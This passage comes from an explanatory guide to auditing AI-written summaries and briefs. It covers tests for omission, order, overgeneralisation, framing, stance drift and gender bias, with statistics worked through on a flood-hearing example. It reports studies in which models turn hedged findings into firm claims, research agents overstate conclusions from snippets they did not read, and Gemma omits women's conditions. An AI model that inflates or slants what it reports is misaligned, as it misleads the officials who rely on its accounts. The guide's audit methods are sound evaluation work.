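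The Claude models' summaries also covered speeches by members of left-of-centre parties more completely than those by other members. Phi-4's summaries showed the same pattern, but only under hierarchical summarisation, because a single pass dropped too many speakers from every party for a difference to show. To find out why, the researchers split BERTScore into two parts, one measuring how much of the speech reached the summary and the other how much of what the summary attributed to the speaker was supported by the speech. The favoured parties scored higher mainly on the first part, so the summaries tended to leave out more of what other members said rather than misreport it.

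The comparison of parties allowed for speaking order, but not for the language or length of the speech. If parties differ in language or length, some of the gap between them may come from those differences rather than from politics. An office can run the same comparison on its own hearings by marking each witness as a supporter or opponent and calculating coverage separately for each group.

### Moving the speakers and summarising again

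Reordering the source and asking for a new summary tests for a position effect without statistical models. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, did this with 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. In each set, one article supported abortion rights, one opposed them and one was neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every set in all six possible orders, under instructions to represent all sides fairly. Summaries resembled each article slightly more when it came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore. The second and third positions did not differ reliably. Measures of shared wording and factual support showed no reliable effect, so the first article may have influenced the summary's angle more than its facts.

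An auditor can look directly at which findings come and go:

1. Ask for ten summaries of the source in its original order, with the same instructions and length limit each time.
2. Move the passage in question to the front and ask for ten more. Keep whole testimonies or chapters together, and keep definitions ahead of the text that relies on them.
3. Count how many summaries in each set contain the finding.

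The repeats in the original order are essential, because two drafts of the same brief can differ even when nothing has moved. Suppose the masts appear in 2 of the 10 summaries in the original order and in 8 of the 10 with the engineer first. If order made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. With five summaries of each kind, a gap of 1 against 4 would arise by chance about 21% of the time, so it could easily be luck.

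If the masts appear in neither set, their position was not the main problem, and the auditor should look at the instructions or at how briefly the engineer made the point. If they appear in nearly all of both sets, the minister's draft left them out by chance, and a second draft would probably have included them.

Moving one passage works when the auditor already suspects a problem with it. To search for unknown problems, the auditor can rotate the whole source. This means making four versions, which start at the beginning, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and moving any earlier material to the end. Each witness's testimony then appears in four different positions, mostly with the same neighbours. The auditor can list everything that appears in any of the four summaries and compare it with the reference list. Rotation suits hearings and collections of separate documents.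 It is less reliable for a report whose chapters build on each other, because a change in the summary may come from the broken argument rather than the new position.

Some researchers have also used shuffling to reduce the effect of order. *LaMSUM* (2024) describes a system for summarising reports of harassment that shuffles the posts several times, has a model pick the most representative ones from each version, and combines the selections by vote. Voting is risky for a brief because it would discard a finding that surfaces in only one version, as the one about the masts might. Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o, rather than a vote, to combine the summaries from every possible order, and the result was less faithful than an ordinary summary. It is safer to give a person the full list of findings and let them choose.

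### Whether the brief changed the order

A model can keep every finding but change their order. *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which researchers asked models to describe a list of topics and varied its order. Some models changed the order in their answers, and some dropped topics. An auditor needs to know how far the order of findings in a brief departs from their order of importance.

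Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$ (tau), measures this by looking at the findings two at a time. For each pair, the auditor notes whether the brief puts them in the same order as the reference list. If $C$ pairs are in the same order, $D$ pairs are in the opposite order, and there are $n$ findings, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The denominator is the total number of pairs. A brief in exactly the same order as the list scores 1, and one in the reverse order scores −1.

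Suppose the reference list for the flood hearing puts the masts first, the 96% second and the cost saving third. A redrafted brief opens with the 96%, then covers the cost saving and ends with the masts.

| Pair | First on the reference list | First in the brief | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masts and 96% | Masts | 96% | No |
| Masts and cost saving | Masts | Cost saving | No |
| 96% and cost saving | 96% | 96% | Yes |

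One pair agrees and two disagree, so $\tau$ = (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

It also helps to calculate $\tau$ against the order of the source. If the hearing report covers the trial results first, then the costs and then the engineer's testimony, the redraft has the same order and scores 1. A score of 1 against the source and −0.33 against the reference list suggests that the model kept the report's order instead of moving the most important finding up. Telling the model to open with whatever could change the decision may be enough to correct this.

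With only three findings, $\tau$ can take just four values, and a random order has a one-in-six chance of scoring a perfect 1. Even with ten findings, which make 45 pairs, a score between about −0.5 and 0.5 could easily be chance. The formula counts every pair equally, so swapping the top two findings lowers the score as much as swapping the bottom two. A minister who stops reading after the first paragraph would notice only the first swap.

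Omissions do not affect $\tau$, because the auditor can rank only the findings that the brief contains. The minister's original brief put the 96% first and the cost saving second, which matches their order in the reference list, so it scores a perfect 1 without mentioning the masts. An auditor should therefore report $\tau$ next to weighted coverage, and separately record where the top finding on the reference list appears in the brief.

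## Checking whether cautious findings became firm ones

A brief can include every important finding in the right order and still overgeneralise, by stating some of them more broadly or firmly than the source does. Leaving out a few words is usually enough to cause this, so it rarely requires a false statement.

Suppose the hearing report describes the trials of the phone alerts like this:

> In three dry-weather trials, alerts reached 2,400 of the 2,500 phones that residents had registered (96%). The trial manager said that the result might not hold in a storm. Nobody measured how many residents the sirens reached.

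A summary can make this result firmer in four steps:

| Change | Wording in the summary |
|---|---|
| The sample and conditions disappear | Alerts reached 96% of phones |
| The number disappears | Alerts reached residents' phones |
| The past tense becomes the present | Alerts reach residents' phones |
| The observation becomes advice | The valleys should switch to phone alerts |

Without the sample, the minister can't tell that the trials excluded people who never registered a phone. Dropping the number produces a generic, a statement about a whole category without specifying how many of its members it covers, as when "some patients improved" becomes "patients improved". The present tense then extends the result to future floods, including storm floods. Nobody made the comparison with the sirens that the advice depends on.

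### 4,900 summaries by ten models

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often models turn cautious findings into firm ones, using 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were summaries of abstracts from 200 papers, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles.

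Two researchers classed a text as generalised if its statements of results included a generic, a generalisation in the present tense or a recommendation. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, classed 100 of them independently. Agreement was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts were generalised. Twenty of the abstracts were themselves generalised. The plain prompt only asked for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

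| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The paper's headline figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. These percentages come from subtracting the 20 generalised abstracts from each model's count of generalised summaries. DeepSeek had 46 under the plain prompt, which gives 26%, and LLaMA 3.3 had 93 under the accuracy prompt, which gives 73%.

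Six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the abstracts did. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggested using Claude to summarise science. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet still produced 40 generalised summaries, twice the number of generalised abstracts and only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which was among the six.

Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. One possible reason is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable. The experiment did not test this. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks words, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised summary by 76%.

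### The comparison with human experts

Each of the 100 full articles also had a summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that medical experts write for clinicians. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more generalised than the articles, while the human summaries were not. The odds of generalisation were 4.85 times as high in these models' summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

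If a share $p$ of summaries is generalised, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. This ratio can mislead, as LLaMA 3.3's results on the medical abstracts show. LLaMA generalised 89 of 100 summaries, so its odds were 89/11, or about 8.1. The odds for the abstracts were 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is therefore about 32, even though 89% is only about four and a half times 20%.

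The same caution applies to the odds ratio of 4.85, which the paper's abstract describes as "nearly five times more likely". If 5% of the human summaries were generalised, that ratio would imply that about 20% of the models' summaries were, roughly four times as many. If 40% of the human summaries were, it would imply 76%, less than twice as many. The interval shows that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the odds ratio doesn't measure how badly any summary overstated its article, and it averages over very different models. The published coefficients give odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo (used through its programming interface), 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

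The human writers were also unusually well qualified. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that *Journal Watch* may not represent human summaries in general, and that press officers, who have reasons to hype research, might overgeneralise more. The study has no data on policy officials working to a deadline.

### Why asking for accuracy backfired

The accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalised summary by a factor of 1.90 (interval 1.11 to 3.26). The number of generalised summaries from DeepSeek rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, as its number fell from 31 to 24. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall.

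Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant, but present it as an untested idea. The coding may also have contributed, because one generalised claim was enough to class a whole summary as generalised. A prompt that produced longer summaries would give such a claim more chances to appear, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

They tried only three kinds of prompt and call for more testing. Their result is a good reason not to rely on a general request for accuracy, but other instructions may work better. A model can follow an instruction to avoid inaccuracies and still drop the word "may", because dropping it need not introduce an invented fact.

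More specific instructions have helped. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested three models from 2025 on 1,200 clinical documents in which doctors had marked diagnoses with terms such as "likely", "possible" or "unclear". When the models summarised these documents for another clinician, they dropped about half of the diagnoses and findings. Of those they kept, 38 to 42% became definite, while only about 2% became more cautious. When the researchers told the models to preserve uncertain statements, rely only on the source and add no interpretations, the share that became definite fell to between 24 and 29%.

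That is still about one in four. However, when one of the models was shown single phrases and asked how certain each was, it chose the right level out of five 78% of the time. It could recognise many of the distinctions that summaries lose, so a separate check may catch some of the caution dropped from the first draft.

### When a broader claim is a mistake

The psychologist Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that summaries are supposed to generalise. He points out that the study uses abstracts, which are cautious, as its standard, so it counts any wider inference as an error even if most readers would find it reasonable. Researchers go further than their abstracts in their discussion sections, where they explain what a result might mean. On this view, the study measures how closely models keep to the wording of abstracts and can't separate exaggeration from ordinary interpretation.

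Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this. They say they did not judge whether a broader claim was justified, and that generics can be useful for explaining science. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get claims of the same scope as the source's, because the researchers may have kept their claims narrow for lack of evidence.

The paper's examples vary in how likely they are to mislead a reader. In one, bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated", which would mislead few readers. In another, a trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe option for such patients, leaving out the dose, the comparison, the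 duration and the lack of effect on body mass index. The coding counts both examples as overgeneralised, so the rates measure how often the wording became broader, not how often it would mislead a reader.

Abstracts may not be as cautious as the objection assumes. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly articles from eight journals stated their main result. The discussion sections stated it least strongly in six journals, while the sections were about equal in the other two, which covered the humanities and social sciences. A model's ratings of one publisher's journals are limited evidence, and a discussion can state the main result modestly while speculating about its implications. Still, a brief that matches the abstract may already be firmer than the rest of the paper, so the checker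 should also read the results and discussion.

Whether generics mislead also depends on how people read them. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine, written as generics, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each finding applied, from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (everyone). The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

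Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. A scientist can therefore write a generic with a narrow meaning in mind, and a minister may take it more broadly. Experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, so a doctorate in another subject may not help the minister much, though each of those groups had only about 20 people. ChatGPT-5 rated the generics 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points higher.

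The follow-up also weakens one of the original recommendations, that developers should make models summarise results in the past tense. The past tense made findings seem less widely applicable and slightly more credible. But laypeople still took past-tense findings to apply much more widely than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did. When asked for the best wording, 64% of the people who answered chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of its 50 answers.

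In a brief, stating the limits of the evidence matters more than keeping the original tense. The minister needs to know what the alert trials imply for a storm. The brief can include that inference if it states who made it and that the trials took place in dry weather.

### Results for models from 2026

The ten models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on the Peters and Chin-Yee article itself, with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same kinds of generalisation. The test covered only that article, and Grawitch calls it anecdotal.

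The nearest substitute is a study of longer reports that draw on many sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven AI systems that research questions online and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one model gathered supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for anything that qualified or contradicted the conclusion. A third model scored the conclusion from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence. The table gives the results for the largest of their four sets of questions.

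| System | Materially too strong (3 or more) | Severely too strong (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 4% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more in a sample, though the annotator's score was usually within a point of the model's. The ranking differs from the 2025 ranking, since the Claude models now overstate about twice as often as OpenAI's. The tasks are too different to show that either developer's models have changed, but advice from 2025 on which model to choose is no longer safe to follow.

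The systems overstated conclusions partly because they opened few of the pages they cited. Sonnet 5 opened 2% of them and Luna 19%, relying otherwise on search snippets. When the researchers gave Sonnet 5 the full documents, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 51%. Instructions to match each claim to its evidence reduced it to 44% without the documents and 25% with them. For Luna, the documents and instructions together reduced the share from 29% to 12%. An office that summarises a single report normally supplies the whole text, so it would only have to add the instructions.

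Singha Roy and colleagues also describe overstatement that doesn't come from dropping words. A system combines several findings, each supported on its own, into a conclusion that no source tested. For example, a brief might combine the 96% figure with the cost saving and call the alerts a cheaper and equally reliable replacement for the sirens.

Models can become less cautious about causal claims when asked for advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six scenarios in which two things occurred together but the data couldn't show that one caused the other. In an academic setting, the models avoided drawing a causal conclusion in 92 to 100% of their answers. When the prompt asked for practical advice, they did so in only 7 to 18%. A follow-up asking the model to reconsider whether the relationship was causal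 restored the caution in 71 to 100% of cases. The study tested answers to questions, all about companies' use of AI, so results for summaries might differ. But a request for a brief with recommendations resembles the practical prompt, so it is safer to ask for the findings first and the recommendations separately.

Summaries of hearings carry an extra risk because people hedge differently when they speak. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that condensing the transcripts of Japanese videos tended to remove conversational hedges and make formal ones relatively more prominent. A summary may therefore remove more caution from a witness's statement "I'm not sure, but I'd guess it holds" than from a written submission that says the result "may" hold.

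### Listing what was attached to each finding

To check a brief for overgeneralisation, the auditor takes the main findings from the reference list and, for each one, copies out every number, population, comparison and hedge that the source attaches to it, along with the conditions of the test. The auditor then marks which of these reached the brief. The minister's brief said that the alerts "reached 96% of phones in trials":

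| Attached to the finding | In the hearing report | In the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,400 of 2,500 phones (96%) | Partly kept: the percentage only |
| Population | Phones that residents had registered | Lost |
| Conditions | Three trials in dry weather | Partly kept: "in trials" |
| Comparison | None made with the sirens | Lost |
| Hedge | Might not hold in a storm | Lost |

The brief has room for only some of these details. It can leave out the number of trials, but it should mention the dry weather and the registered phones, because either could change the minister's decision. One sentence can restore both: "In dry weather, alerts reached 96% of the phones residents had registered, but the trial manager warned that storms might change this." This is more than twice as long as the original, so the auditor should cut something less important to make room.

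The auditor also underlines words in the brief such as "proves", "ensures", "will" and "should", and looks for the source passage behind each, because working only from the source would miss stronger wording that the brief has added. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty that suit this step, such as whether the summary turns a hypothesis into a fact, changes "possible" to "likely", or presents one study's claim as a general consensus.

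Quotations next to each claim can speed up checking, but someone has to compare them with the whole claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions from medical guidelines and support every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% and partly supported nearly all the others. Adding quotations from the same guideline sections raised the fully supported share to 85%, so the guidelines did support most of the claims, but the model had not quoted enough of the text to show it. Similarly, quoting "reached 2,400 of the 2,500 phones" would confirm the minister's 96% but leave out the weather.

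## Checking whether the framing changed

A brief can keep the right findings in the right order, with all their caveats, and still steer readers towards one view of them. Such a brief passes a faithfulness check and may score well on coverage, so an auditor has to check separately for changed framing.

### What counts as framing

Researchers usually start from a definition by the American communication scholar Robert Entman. According to Entman (1993), in *Framing*, framing a matter means picking out some parts of it and giving them more prominence in a text, so as to promote a certain definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. Two sentences about the flood hearing show how this differs from error:

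> Unless someone pays for backup batteries, people in two valleys will get no phone alerts when storms cut power to the masts.

> Phone alerts will need extra spending on backup batteries in two valleys, where storms cut power to the masts.

Both sentences are true, and both mention the power cuts and the batteries. In the first, the problem is that people get no warning, so a minister might keep the sirens until the batteries are in place. In the second, the problem is a bill, which the minister might just subtract from the savings. A sentence saying that the masts already have batteries would be a factual error.

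Entman added that a frame depends on what it omits as much as on what it includes, so framing overlaps with omission and order. An auditor looking for framing asks whether these choices together support one interpretation. The auditor can use Entman's four functions as a checklist, noting what the source presents as the problem, the cause, the party at fault and the remedy for each main point, and then doing the same for the brief. Many sentences perform none of these functions, so the list is usually short.

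### Framing in one-sentence news summaries

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares 27 models' summaries of BBC news articles with the one-sentence, human-written summaries that came with the articles. In one case, the human summary said a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat in burgers and sausages sold in South Africa. A model wrote that a "growing scandal" over meat products had hit the country. The researchers consider both summaries compatible with the facts, although a strict fact-checker might ask what in the article supports "growing".

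Three OpenAI models labelled each of 15,499 summaries as framed or not framed, and the majority decided. To test these labels, an expert in framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure. Agreement between the experts and the models was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts saw framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had labelled as framed, and in 16.3% of the others. The researchers used these figures to correct the rates. If the models labelled a share $s$ of a system's summaries as framed, its corrected rate is

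$$0.778\,s + 0.163\,(1 - s).$$

No system can therefore score below 16.3% or above 77.8%, and a 10-point gap in the labels shrinks to about 6 points. The correction also assumes that the labelling models make the same mistakes with every system, which the researchers did not test.

By this measure, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those about health and science. Nearly all the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, framed political news more often than people did, and many also did so for health and science. Smaller models often framed less than people did, perhaps because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Models trained further on these BBC summaries framed less often than the same models without that training, so good examples of plain writing may help.

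The study measures how often summaries are framed, not how often a model changes the framing, so a summary that faithfully repeats a slanted article counts as framed. Framed texts were longer on average than unframed ones, which may explain part of the gap between models and people. All 27 systems date from 2024 or earlier, and some are as old as GPT-2.

### Changes in sentiment

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared each summary with its source, but measured framing only by sentiment. GPT-4o-mini classed 1,000 product reviews, 1,000 news interviews and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often the class changed. They also counted summaries that favoured early text, meaning those more similar to the first third of the source than to the middle third by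 a set margin.

| Model | Sentiment changed: reviews | Sentiment changed: interviews | Favoured early text: reviews | Favoured early text: interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

In the interviews, under 1% of summaries reversed the framing between positive and negative. The rest of the changes were to or from neutral.

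Much of the measured change could be labelling error. When the researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with the star ratings on 500 reviews, 92% matched. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were unrelated, about 15% of pairs would appear to change even if none did. That is roughly the rate measured for three of the four models on reviews. The mistakes are probably related, since an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary, so the share of false changes should be lower than 15%. The researchers did not check the labels on the interviews.

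Sentiment is also a crude measure of framing. Both sentences about the batteries are mildly negative, so comparing their sentiment would show no difference. Entman warned against adding up positive and negative terms as if they all influenced readers equally.

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, and none worked in every case. One, a prompt telling the model to be unbiased and preserve the sentiment, lowered Llama 3 8B's rate on interviews from 21.9% to 21.0% but raised Llama 3.2 3B's rate on reviews from 14.9% to 24.0%. All four models tested are small or old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

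### Mild opinions that become strong ones

Liu, Bien and colleagues included a newer model, GPT-5.4, in *Stance Drift* (October 2026). They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances on it, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words from that stance. The same model, with no memory of writing the argument, then read it and chose which of the five stances it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions.

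Across nine models, the original stance came back 44 to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. GPT-5.4 averaged 59%, but the average hides a sharp divide:

| Stance given to GPT-5.4 | Came back unchanged |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

Mild opinions mostly became strong ones on the same side. The best remedy was to have GPT-5.4 review its own work as an impartial outsider would and reason for longer, which raised the average to 77.5%.

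To find out whether the errors came from the model's writing or its reading, nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether people should stop using AI. When the model was told to agree mildly, most readers took all 20 of its arguments as disagreement, so the error was in the writing. When it was told to disagree mildly, readers saw the mild disagreement it was asked for, but the model classified the arguments as strong disagreement, which was a reading error. The test covered only one proposition, and a model might be unusual on that one.

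The errors in reading are relevant to a hearing, although the experiment did not involve summaries and a witness's own words give a model more information than a one-word stance. The minister's brief said that most witnesses backed the change. If some of them backed phone alerts only if the sirens stayed for another winter, "backed" is too strong. An auditor can place each main witness on the five-point scale twice, once from the transcript and once from the brief. A person should do this, because a model may read both texts as stronger than they are.

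### Newer models and political news

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 1,000 American news articles that a media-rating project had labelled as left, centre or right. They then used Gemini 3 Pro to classify the political leaning of the summaries. When the models were told to summarise faithfully, the summary's leaning matched the article's label only 38 to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Across the study, most mismatches were summaries that Gemini classified as centrist.

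The judge may account for most of this apparently strong drift to the centre. In a separate test on full articles, Gemini matched the labels only about 47% of the time, an agreement score of 0.2 on the scale where 0 is chance. It did only slightly better on the articles than on the summaries, and it too tended to call things centrist. The study gives better evidence that instructions matter. When GPT-5 was asked for a left-leaning summary, Gemini recognised the result as left-leaning 89% of the time. A few slanted words in an office's standard prompt could therefore affect every brief it produces.

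Models that label framing can also be swayed by it. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of models changed their judgments of how misleading and how serious the same Chinese news story was when its headline was framed differently. Giving the models the full article substantially reduced the effect on seriousness. A model that checks a brief for framing should therefore have the source as well.

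### The same care notes for a man and a woman

All these studies depend on a person or model recognising framing. A controlled comparison needs less judgement. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used social workers' real notes about older people receiving care from a London council. The notes described each person's needs in 200 to 500 words.

Comparing summaries of men's notes with summaries of women's notes would show little about the model, because the men and women may have had different needs. The same difficulty affects the party differences that Cunningham and colleagues found in debate summaries. Rickman therefore made a second version of every note that changed only the person's gender, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". If a model treats both alike, then for any note $x$ and any health problem $h$ mentioned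 in it,

$$P(h \text{ in summary} \mid x, \text{woman}) = P(h \text{ in summary} \mid x, \text{man}).$$

The needs are identical in both versions, so only the gender or chance can make the summaries differ. Repeating the comparison enough times makes chance an unlikely explanation.

Llama 3 did the rewriting, and Rickman dropped any pair whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. Notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts were also excluded, since a swap would have changed their meaning. That left notes on 617 people. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, for a total of 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The university's press release, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.)

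Two of the models were from 2019, and their summaries differed somewhat by gender. The main comparison was between Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024. Each wrote 3,702 summaries per gender.

| Terms in the summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |

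Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Gemma also used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times against 105, and "disabled" 18 times against once. It used "despite" more for women, often to say that a woman was managing despite her impairments. Women's summaries were also more likely to open by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs"), which uses space without saying what the needs are.

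In one pair of summaries, the man had been in hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a term was not in the notes. Gemma had therefore mostly omitted women's conditions rather than invented conditions for men.

Sentiment scores alone would have been misleading. Gemma's summaries were more negative about men, but this may work in men's favour, because councils allocate care according to need and a more negative summary may get someone more help. Rickman also had to drop one of the three sentiment tools tried, because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original notes.

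The study does not show that any woman received less care, because nobody measured social workers' decisions. Social workers also normally meet the person, which could make up for a bland summary. The differences were small on average. Assuming no summary used the word twice, "unable" appeared in 10% of men's summaries and 7.5% of women's. Individual omissions can still matter, as when one woman's summary left out her infection.

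It is also unclear which models councils use. LSE says over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but doesn't name the models. Both 2024 models were small versions that have since been superseded, and the notes were much shorter than a full case file. Llama 3's good result may not hold for other material, since Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 on Wikipedia texts.

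Gender can also affect the output of larger commercial models, at least when they make decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites tests in which swapping a patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions by five proprietary models. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Running a swap test

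An office can apply the same method to a party, country or organisation named in its own documents:

1. Choose something that should make no difference to the brief. Presenting the engineer as an employee of the siren manufacturer would be a bad swap, because a minister ought to know that a witness stands to gain from keeping the sirens. The engineer's gender is a good one, and so is the party of a legislator who repeats the warning.
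2. Change every trace of it, including names, pronouns and abbreviations, and read the result for contradictions. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) describes excluding sentences that mention an event or role by which a model could recognise the original politician.
3. Make a control version with a change that should matter even less. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, replaced some names with others of the same gender and ethnic association. If that alters the output as much as changing the gender, gender is not the cause. For parties, the control can be a version that names no party, as in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026).
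4. Summarise each version several times with the same model, prompt and length limit.
5. Replace the swapped names with a neutral label, so that whoever compares the summaries can't tell which version they came from. Then record the verbs that introduce the person's statements, the adjectives attached to them, and how early they appear.

Suppose a legislator repeats the engineer's warning, and the auditor makes two versions, one with the legislator in the governing party and one with them in the opposition. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if party made no difference.

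| In ten summaries of each version | Governing party | Opposition | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislator "warned" (in the others, "claimed") | 9 | 3 | 2% |
| The summary calls the problem "serious" | 7 | 3 | 18% |
| The warning is in the first half | 6 | 4 | 66% |

Only the verbs stand out, but the auditor made three comparisons, and each extra comparison raises the chance that one will look striking by luck. With 20 unrelated comparisons, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold by luck is 64%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 1.7% here, so even the result for the verbs narrowly misses it. The auditor should generate a new set of summaries and test only the verbs.

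### How many summaries are enough

As in the test for position effects, each version needs several summaries to allow for chance. This applies even with the random choice of words switched off. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering on Korean policy reports, notes that outputs vary even under settings meant to make them identical.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, recommend a permutation test. The auditor pools the summaries of both versions, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups, and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Three summaries of each version can be split in 20 ways, and even if the real groups differ completely, 2 of the 20 splits will be equally extreme, a probability of 10%. With four of each, there are 70 ways, and the probability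 falls to about 3%. The auditor therefore needs at least four summaries of each version to pass the 5% threshold, and four are enough only when the groups don't overlap at all.

Most differences take more summaries to detect. The table gives the approximate number needed per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% threshold.

| How often a word appears in each version | Summaries needed per version |
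|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 10 |
| 70% and 40% | 42 |
| 60% and 50% | 390 |
| 10% and 7.5% (roughly Gemma's "unable") | 1,800 or more |

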